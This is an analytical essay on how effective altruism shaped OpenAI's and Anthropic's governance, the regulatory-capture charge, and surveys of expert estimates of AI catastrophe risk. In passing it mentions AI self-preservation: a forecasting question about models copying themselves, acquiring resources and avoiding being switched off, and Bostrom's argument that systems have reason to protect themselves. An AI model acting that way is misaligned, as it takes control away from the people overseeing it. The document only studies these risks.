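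In their later accounts, the directors mostly questioned Altman's honesty. In May 2024 Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that for at least a year he had considered removing Altman. He had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of the memo was based on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

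The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's removal for OpenAI's new board. It reported in March 2024 that the old board had lost trust in him and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in that conclusion, published only a summary. But Emmett Shear, who worries about AI risk and was the old directors' choice as interim chief executive, had also said that they did not remove Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

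Effective altruism isn't needed to explain Altman's dismissal, since two directors from outside the movement voted for it and one of them had written the case against him. It may help explain what the board did next. Sutskever testified that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied to the effect that this would be consistent with the company's mission. OpenAI's charter put humanity ahead of investors, so a director could have said this without being an effective altruist, but it is an unusual thing for any director to say. The directors' legal control gave them little power once employees and Microsoft had sided with Altman. Six years after the grant, the movement had lost the influence over OpenAI's governance that Open Philanthropy had hoped to gain.

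### Anthropic's founders and first investors

Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has much closer ties to effective altruism. Some of these ties began with an interest in charity that had nothing to do with AI. Dario Amodei discovered GiveWell after his father died in 2006, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s “Weird” Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal profile. In KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, his co-founder Jared Kaplan recalls that the two spent a car journey as doctoral students discussing which causes could do the most good.

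Amodei signed the Giving What We Can pledge in 2010. Two other founders, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, have also signed it, and Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026) cites the Journal's count of at least 50 current and former employees who have signed. But until 2014 the pledge covered only poverty in developing countries, so Amodei's signature is no evidence of his views on AI.

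The ties through Karnofsky do concern AI. He and the Amodeis shared a group house in San Francisco that, over the years, was home to more than half of Anthropic's founding team. In January 2025 he joined the company to help with its safety strategy, as Fortune (2025) reported. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory together. (Transformer itself gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.)

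Donors to the movement also supplied much of Anthropic's early capital. Jaan Tallinn led its first investment round, of $124 million, in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million of a $580 million round. Their shares carried no voting rights, and FTX's bankruptcy managers later sold them. By the time Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public, it had raised $141 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), of which these two rounds made up about 0.5%. The early investors helped Anthropic get started but have had little financial influence over it since Amazon and Google invested.

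After Bankman-Fried went to prison, Dario Amodei said he did not consider himself an effective altruist. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Some members of the movement, including an Anthropic employee, found such answers misleading given how many ties there are. The Amodeis may have changed their minds, and after FTX they also had a commercial reason to avoid the name. An official can accept that the label doesn't fit them and still not know whether Anthropic's view of the danger came partly from people in the movement.

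### What reached company policy

The best-documented route from the movement into company policy is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in September 2023, tied each level of dangerous ability in a model to safeguards the company had to have in place. Anthropic credited the evaluation group now called METR, which had EA funding, with helping to develop it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to governments' request that they do the same.

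But a person's ties to the movement don't predict which policies they will support. According to Transformer, Karnofsky led the rewrite of the policy that Anthropic published in February 2026. Semafor reported that the new version dropped the company's promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Karnofsky argued for measures that let companies reduce risk without slowing down. Many others in the movement would have kept the promise.

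Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is another visible link to effective altruism. In early 2025 its trustees included a former managing director of GiveWell and Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, five trustees jointly hold one share, which pays them nothing and which they cannot sell. The share lets them elect three of the seven directors, and other shareholders elect three more. The trustees nominate the seventh, but only with the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control.

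*Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports from the company's filing that the founders keep 50.1 per cent of the ordinary votes. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which looks to him like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. The trustees' appointments to the board, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, are public, but the public record doesn't show whether the trustees have ever changed a decision about a model.

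Anthropic's founders and employees may soon fund the effective altruism movement. The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares to philanthropy, a stake worth $112 billion at the November 2026 share-sale price. The pledge is voluntary and revocable, and they have not said who will receive the money. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of non-profits that might review the company's safety claims. This is a more serious conflict of interest than the shared house was in 2017, because officials who distrust a company's own tests turn to such reviewers. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, already accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

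### Do the warnings serve to keep competitors out?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the government to write rules that suit it. The chief executives of Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta have also criticised Amodei, directly or indirectly. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, one of their complaints is that he exaggerates the danger of open models, which compete with Anthropic's closed ones.

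The economics behind the accusation are sound. Suppose a safety rule cost every developer $20 million a year. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so at that pace the rule would take about 0.06 per cent of its annual revenue. A start-up with $20 million in annual sales would lose all of its revenue. Rules on testing before release are hardest on open models, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

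Jensen Huang of Nvidia went further, claiming that Amodei thinks AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an outrageous lie. Fortune (2025) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic has often described AI's benefits better than self-described optimists have. Actions that make sense only if Anthropic believes its own warnings would be better evidence of its sincerity than his denials.

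| What Anthropic did | Effect on competitors | Cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Held back its first chatbot, ready in summer 2022, until March 2023 | Left the market to OpenAI | Large, in hindsight |
| Asked California in 2024 to drop a new regulator from a safety bill | Made the bill easier on every large developer | None |
| Endorsed California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, in 2025 | Put the heaviest duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million | Small, since it already published much of what the law requires |
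| Stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies in 2025 | Denied them its models but left the sales to others | Low hundreds of millions of dollars, by an executive's estimate |
| Refused some military uses of its models | Left the contracts to others | A long dispute with the Pentagon |

The California cases count against a simple story of regulatory capture. A company that wanted to shut out small competitors would be unlikely to ask for fewer regulatory powers or back a law that exempts those competitors from its heaviest duties. But the cases don't prove that Anthropic was sincere, because it gave up little by taking either position. Its delay in releasing its chatbot is stronger evidence of sincerity. A paper Toner co-wrote in October 2023 praised the delay as a costly signal, meaning an action that a company would probably not take if it were bluffing. Toner says Altman tried to push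 her off OpenAI's board after the paper appeared.

Amodei's behaviour in private also suggests that he believes what he says. At OpenAI, according to The Information's profile, he wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed colleagues printed copies. Before GPT-3's training began, his safety team worried that the model might reach human-level ability, and this worry delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months. No regulator was watching, and the fear turned out to be mistaken. In 2026 he rejected a proposal to improve Anthropic's image by advertising AI's medical benefits, because he thought this time the survival of humanity was at stake.

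Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* reports that the company's reputation for safety also helps it win corporate customers, so its caution doesn't prove that it is sincere. The warnings in its share filing don't prove it either. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that these include "existential risks", but companies routinely list everything that could go wrong, partly because shareholders can sue over a risk they weren't told about. Anthropic also had reason to reassure investors, and Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays the danger down quite a lot. A columnist in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) was also unconvinced by the filing's promises, pointing out that public shareholders will have no say in how the company is run.

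People can benefit from beliefs they sincerely hold, and The New Republic argues that effective altruism makes this easier by giving rich people a moral excuse to pursue wealth and power. The evidence suggests that Anthropic's leaders believe AI is dangerous, and they also tend to favour rules their company can accept. Officials should trust their reports of what a model did in a test more than their advice on who should be regulated, because a government institute with access to the model can repeat the test.

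### Did the movement speed AI up?

According to the Economist leader in the Hindustan Times, effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic so that people who understood the dangers of AI would control it. But by creating more laboratories, and therefore more competition, they "probably accelerated AI's progress" and so hastened what they feared.

The 2017 grant of $30 million is the weakest part of this case. OpenAI already existed, its founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, and Microsoft invested $1 billion two years later. The grant may have paid for experiments that would otherwise have been delayed, but OpenAI would probably have survived without it.

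The movement's people did more to speed up AI than its money did. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his future co-founders were among the first to recognise the "scaling hypothesis", the idea that models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power. Several of them then worked on GPT-3, which persuaded much of the industry that the hypothesis was right. Training from human ratings, which Christiano worked on as safety research, also turned language models into products that ordinary people wanted to use. Others would eventually have made these advances, since Baidu researchers had reported similar patterns in 2017 and Google had its own chatbot before ChatGPT. But speeding AI up by a year or two matters a great deal to people who think the world needs time to prepare.

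The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI had hurried to release ChatGPT partly because its leaders had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Anthropic had held back its model to avoid starting a race, but if the report is correct, its work on the model helped to start one.

The founders argue that safety researchers need to study the most advanced models, and that a careful company at the front can change how the others behave. Dario Amodei told Time in 2023 that he hoped Anthropic's presence would make other companies more like it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did copy its idea of a scaling policy, which supports him. But competitors have changed Anthropic too. According to Mowshowitz, the company's plan now depends on using AI to build better AI, and its filing tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry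 to slow down, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as ruling out Anthropic slowing down alone.

Effective altruists at the AI companies very probably sped up the arrival of powerful systems to some degree, though nobody can say how fast AI would have advanced without them. They also made sure that those companies had staff who looked for catastrophic dangers and told governments about them. Both affect how policymakers judge AI risk, since capable systems had alarmed Bengio and Hinton.

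## Whether experts' risk estimates follow their ties to the movement

If effective altruism has changed what experts think about AI, experts with ties to the movement should give higher estimates of the danger than similar experts without such ties. Researchers could check this fairly easily, but explaining any difference would be harder because the movement attracts people who are already worried about AI.

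Members of the effective altruism movement could be far more worried about AI than other researchers even if the movement never changed anyone's mind. In a hypothetical case, a tenth of AI researchers think a catastrophe is a serious possibility. Half of them join the movement to find colleagues and work, and so do 2 per cent of the other researchers. About 74 per cent of members would then be worried, against 5 per cent of non-members.

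Surveying the same random sample of AI researchers every year about their ties to the movement and their risk estimates could help distinguish persuasion from self-selection. If most of them became worried only after joining, persuasion would be the more likely cause, though a new chatbot might have led them to worry and join at about the same time. A fellowship with more good applicants than places could provide a better test by choosing fellows by lottery and comparing the winners' estimates with the losers' a few years later. But this comparison would miss any influence the movement had on both groups, such as through newspaper coverage of its arguments.

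Surveys taken before and after an event can also measure persuasion, but usually among people who chose to attend. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the answers 89 people gave before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Such an audience is unlikely to be typical of Harvard, let alone of AI researchers.

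### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The best-known comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the EA-funded Forecasting Research Institute ran online from June to October 2022. Eighty experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI. The rest worked on biological risks, nuclear weapons, climate or long-run risks in general.

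Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, described the recruitment on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The organisers approached university laboratories, companies and think tanks, and asked their professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which were experts. An invitation, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, also appeared on the effective altruism movement's forum. Karger calls the result a "convenience sample" and does not claim it represents experts in general.

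The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion beneath it, and from Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

| Median estimate, by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
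|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI specialists) | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% (nuclear specialists) | 0.074% |

People sometimes mistake the figures of 6 and 1 per cent for the estimates about AI. Karger did so himself in the interview.

Rewarding accuracy on long-range questions was difficult, because a small bonus payable in 2100 would not make anyone work harder in 2022. For short-range questions, the organisers set money aside to pay the best forecasters in 2024 and 2030. For long-range ones, they first asked participants what they believed, with no reward, and then paid them for correctly guessing what the superforecasters and other experts would say. The organisers had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions with known answers. People paid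 to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people paid for neither. However, the main published estimates are the ones participants gave without a reward.

Participants could also win money for persuading others, but very few changed their minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger thinks the dropouts made changes of mind harder to measure but did not much affect the final estimates.

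Astral Codex Ten quotes an account of the discussions by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most. He thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a small fraction of the participants.

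### How much of the gap the ties could explain

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that about 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts may have been more worried because more of them were effective altruists, but these figures alone are not enough to establish that.

The announcement does not give separate estimates for experts who had been to a meetup and those who hadn't. About 34 of the 80 experts (42 per cent) had been to one. At most, if all 34 gave higher estimates than every other expert, removing them would lower the median to what is now roughly the 29th percentile. That drop could be large or small, depending on how far apart the estimates were. The 42 per cent covers experts in every field, so the share may have been quite different among the 32 AI specialists, who gave the 3 per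 cent estimate.

Meetup attendance is a crude measure of someone's ties to the movement, and it overlaps with working on existential risk. In the year before the tournament, 44 per cent of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11 per cent of the superforecasters. People seldom take up that work unless they think the danger is real.

The estimates for nuclear war help to check whether ties to the movement explain the AI specialists' higher figures. The AI specialists put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did, and the nuclear specialists put the risk from nuclear war a little over seven times as high. Yet effective altruists tend to rate nuclear war as far less likely than AI to end humanity. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 0.1 per cent over a century,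 and the nuclear specialists' figure for extinction alone was more than five times that.

This suggests that specialists in a danger tend to rate it highly whether or not the movement does. However, there were only 12 nuclear specialists, and some of them may have been to meetups too. The gap over AI was also much wider in percentage points. Ties to the movement could therefore have raised the AI specialists' estimates, but the tournament gives no good reason to attribute the whole gap to those ties.

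Participants who rated one danger as high also tended to rate the others as high. Karger thinks this may reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is. Such a belief could lead a person both to expect an AI catastrophe and to find effective altruism appealing, so the two could be correlated without either causing the other.

The movement's estimates may also have influenced people who had no tie to it. The organisers gave participants a list of seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, most of them from EA-linked sources, and four were 5 per cent. One reader of the full report suspected that the experts had been reluctant to give estimates far from that number. This is plausible, but the superforecasters had the same list and their median estimate was below 0.5 per cent.

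Karger and colleagues found that people with strong concerns about AI overestimated how worried other participants would be. This mistake could come from spending most of one's working life among worried colleagues, or from assuming that others think as one does. Participants who were best at guessing other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk, but this skill doesn't necessarily make them good at predicting AI.

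### What later events can settle

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. This weakens the argument that governments should prefer the superforecasters' low estimate because of their better record, but it doesn't support the experts' higher estimate.

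One of the Institute's aims, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, was to learn whether people who are accurate about the next few years also make different forecasts about the distant future. This is hard to test because the two sides disagreed much less about the near future. Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only over the long term. On three questions about how well AI would do on standard tests by 2030, experts and superforecasters differed little or not at all.

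Even the survival of humanity to 2100 would barely help. A 3 per cent chance of extinction is a 97 per cent chance of survival, and a 0.38 per cent chance is 99.62 per cent. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right, and then found people still alive in 2100, should favour the lower one with a confidence of

0.9962 / (0.9962 + 0.97) ≈ 50.7 per cent

The forecasts were also made before ChatGPT was released. When the Institute went back to a few of the participants in May 2023, they mostly kept to their original estimates. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6 to 15 per cent between summer 2022 and summer 2023. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks the site is especially popular with rationalists who worry about existential risk. The rise may therefore show that people who were already worried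 reacted more strongly to the new models than sceptics did.

After reading the tournament's results, however, Alexander reluctantly lowered his own estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 33 per cent to between 20 and 25 per cent. His new estimate was still far above those of both groups.

### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

Some critics of the tournament thought its experts had argued the case for AI risk badly. In response, Josh Rosenberg, Karger and others ran a smaller study with better advocates. Open Philanthropy paid for it, and the organisers asked the foundation's staff and other effective altruists to recommend people who were concerned about AI and could debate it thoughtfully. The organisers chose 11 of the people recommended and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given very low estimates in the tournament.

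At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1 per cent. This 250-fold difference cannot show whether ties to the movement affect estimates, because the organisers picked everyone for their opinions and used the movement to find the concerned participants.

The study is more informative about persuasion. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, wrote to one another, made forecasts and talked on video calls, sometimes with outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant about 30. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that by the end the participants largely understood one another's arguments but had hardly converged. If the movement's arguments were very persuasive to capable outsiders, 80 hours should have changed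 the sceptics' views more. But these sceptics had already remained unconvinced through a four-month tournament, so they were probably harder to persuade than most people.

The researchers then suspected that the two sides might be divided by what they expected to happen in the next few years. They asked participants dozens of questions whose answers would be known by 2030, and how each answer would change their risk estimates. The answer to the best of these questions would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

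The sceptics gave about a 1 per cent chance that an independent group such as METR would conclude that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If one did, they would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in at least 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90 per cent and the concerned group at 88. When the researchers extended the period to 1,000 years and included disasters that would halve the population and greatly reduce human wellbeing, the sceptics put the chance of a terrible outcome at 30 per cent and the concerned group at 40.

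Much of the disagreement was therefore about when AI might become dangerous. Karger also attributes some of it to general views that have little to do with AI, such as how well countries cooperate and whether regulation works. He would like to test whether people who fear AI also think the Cold War came closer to nuclear catastrophe than others do. People may hold such views long before they hear of effective altruism, and the movement would find it difficult to change those views with arguments about AI.

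### Researchers chosen for their papers

Surveys that recruit from lists of published authors avoid some of these problems, because they do not rely on the movement to find people. The largest are by AI Impacts, a research project that has had grants from Open Philanthropy. Its 2023 survey received replies from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, about 15 per cent of those it contacted.

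On one question, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was the same in the 2022 survey, which predated ChatGPT. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds between the two surveys, but the typical researcher apparently did not. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, summarises the results differently, reporting that roughly 40 per cent of respondents saw more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome.

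A minority of that size is too large to consist only of effective altruists. The respondents wrote papers on every part of AI, while the movement has perhaps ten thousand active participants, most of whom have never published at an AI conference. So researchers can take the danger seriously without ties to the movement. Some respondents with no ties of their own could still have got the idea from Bostrom or from a colleague with an EA grant.

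Field's survey is much smaller but also covers researchers' reasons. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and 111 experts (about 10 per cent) took part. The ERA Fellowship, a Cambridge programme for AI safety researchers, paid for the survey, and its fellows made up most of the safety researchers who answered. The table gives the share of respondents who agreed with each statement, followed by each group's average score on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

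| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
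| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

(AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better at science than the best human scientists.)

Field's abstract gives the first figure, the one people are most likely to quote, as 78 per cent. The safety researchers recruited through the fellowship were too few to account for it. They made up about 9 per cent of the sample, so even if all of them agreed, about 75 per cent of the other respondents must have agreed too. But someone can agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks without giving a high estimate of those risks. The percentages for the first two statements add up to 120, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that such risks are generally overstated.

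Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the usual name for Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. Field infers that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

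The evidence for that is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Self-selection could produce the same pattern, since researchers who worry about AI have more reason to read about the idea than those who dismiss the worry.

His survey also contained a small experiment that avoids this problem. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

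Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Reading an extract for five minutes is also very different from spending years among people who discuss the subject every day. Still, this is the only evidence here in which experts were randomly assigned an argument rather than choosing it themselves, and it gives no sign that they are easily persuaded.

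### Who replies, and to what question

About nine in ten of the people Field emailed did not answer, and he acknowledges that researchers already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. If researchers who agreed with the first statement were twice as likely to respond as those who didn't, the true share would be about 63 per cent instead of 77. The majority would disappear only if they were more than three times as likely to respond. The AI Impacts figure is more sensitive to this kind of bias. If researchers who saw more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe were twice as likely to reply, the true share would be 25 per cent instead of 40.

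The wording of a question can affect risk estimates even more than who answers it. AI Impacts asked another group of its 2023 respondents for the probability of extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median was 10 per cent, twice the figure for the broader question, even though one cause cannot be more likely than all the ways AI could lead to that outcome combined.

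The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect in the general public. When it asked people to give the risk of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, instead of a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. One of its employees thought experts and superforecasters would be less affected, because the experts had already considered the subject and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. A critic replied that even a far smaller effect could make an enormous difference, for example by determining whether spending on AI safety passes a government's cost-benefit test.

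People can sometimes estimate a risk more accurately when they have a familiar one for comparison. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez to guess the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She thought it was below one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. He said the right answer was around one in 50,000. Experts have no past extinctions by AI to compare with, so an expert's estimate of 5 per cent may partly reflect the habit of using round percentages for anything that seems unlikely but possible.

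These problems affect low estimates as well, so they don't explain away the concern. But they make small differences between groups hard to interpret, including any difference between experts with and without ties to effective altruism.

That difference remains largely unmeasured. The tournament's organisers asked participants about meetups, but they had recruited some of those participants through the movement. Field and AI Impacts used better lists of researchers but asked them only about AI, not whether they had taken an EA-linked grant or been to a conference. None of these studies surveyed the officials who write AI policy.

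Adding a question about ties to effective altruism to a large survey of authors would be enough to show whether people with ties give different risk estimates. If 2,500 people replied and 5 per cent reported a tie, that group of 125 would be large enough to reliably detect a gap of 20 percentage points between them and the rest. At the same rate, Field's sample would have contained five or six people with ties. Researchers would need to survey the same people again a few years later to find out whether the tie or the worry came first.

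## Scientists who reject the movement's view of AI

Researchers who call catastrophic risks from AI overstated can mean different things. When Field asked for the top misconception about such risks, one respondent wrote that the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Someone could share that worry and still think a superintelligent AI would be dangerous. Another respondent, after reading one of Field's sample warnings, compared its forecast to those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolated from the number of transistors on a chip to human-level intelligence. If this criticism is right, it undermines much of the advice that EA-linked researchers have given governments.

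Many of the objectors work in AI ethics, which studies the harm that AI does now, such as biased decisions, invasions of privacy and faked videos. They are on poor terms with AI safety researchers. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who took a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI, said in November 2022 that he had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant much the same, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

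In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who sympathizes with the AI safety side, thinks Aaronson exaggerated only slightly. He expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that nearly all such demands came from the ethicists. That may be because the safety researchers already had donors and the attention of ministers, and so had less to complain about.

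### Extinction and the harms AI already does

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, is the best-known of these critics. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini found that commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph misclassified as many as a third of darker-skinned women, but almost no lighter-skinned men. She left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, then founded her own institute, DAIR. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), she accused the movement of driving the AI research agenda and creating "a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety. Her charge about the race has held up fairly well, given how much EA-linked researchers contributed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's early models.

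The journal *Nature* made the complaint about attention in a June 2023 editorial, a few weeks after the extinction statement. "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," its editors wrote (quoted in Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). They compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand and argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

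Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break this argument into steps that evidence could support or refute. One step is that talk of extinction increases investment in AI. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they point out that ChatGPT would explain both the investment and the fear. Another is that the extra money distracts people from present harms, though it could just as well pay for work on them. Risto Uuk is hardly neutral, since he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter calling for a pause. Even so, ChatGPT's popularity is a more plausible reason for the investment than warnings of extinction.

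In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether frightening people about extinction makes them care less about bias or lost jobs. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they differed only in content. Everyone then rated AI's dangers. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about extinction differed from the control group's.

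| | Study 1, February 2024 | Study 2, May 2024 | Study 3, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,000 in the US | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | 4,800 in the US |
| AI can cause existential harm (scale of 1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Immediate harm is likely within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
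| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

("Not significant" means that the difference could easily be chance once the number of tests is taken into account.)

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction, with a rise of 0.28, equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point on the scale. The headlines did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms, and in the first study they made people more worried. Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 supports the critics. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 27 hypotheses in that study, and at the usual threshold one or two would look significant by luck. When they repeated the test on a larger sample, the fall disappeared.

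Two studies that Häggström describes agree with this result. In a 2023 experiment, Friedrich found that people who had first read about AI safety were more willing to support work on the problems that ethicists study. Grunewald found that various measures of the attention and resources going to AI ethics rose substantially over the rest of 2023 after the open letters that spring. ChatGPT had made every question about AI more newsworthy, so the letters may have had nothing to do with the increase, but they did not prevent it.

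Warnings of extinction may also hold the public's attention less well than their critics assume. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for campaign groups, argue that such warnings have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. They say concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. But less than a year after their preprint appeared in November 2025, the resignation of a junior Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, set off what the science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect, calls a "frenzied debate" about whether AI would wipe out humanity.

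Gebru and *Nature* were mainly complaining about ministers, legislators and funders, and none of these studies tested them. A survey respondent can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, but a Senate committee has time for only a few AI bills. For this reason, the September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* still calls the question contested. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI overlook documented harms.

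Governments' actions are mixed evidence for the ethicists' fear of crowding out. Britain ruled out work on bias when it renamed its AI institute in 2025, which looks like what they feared. Yet Biden's executive order, to which RAND's researchers contributed, had whole sections on discrimination, privacy and jobs. Money is probably a poor example of crowding out, because Moskovitz and Tuna would sooner have spent theirs on malaria or farm animals than on studies of biased hiring software. Researchers' time is a better example, since a computer scientist who takes a grant to work on extinction risk has less time for other work.

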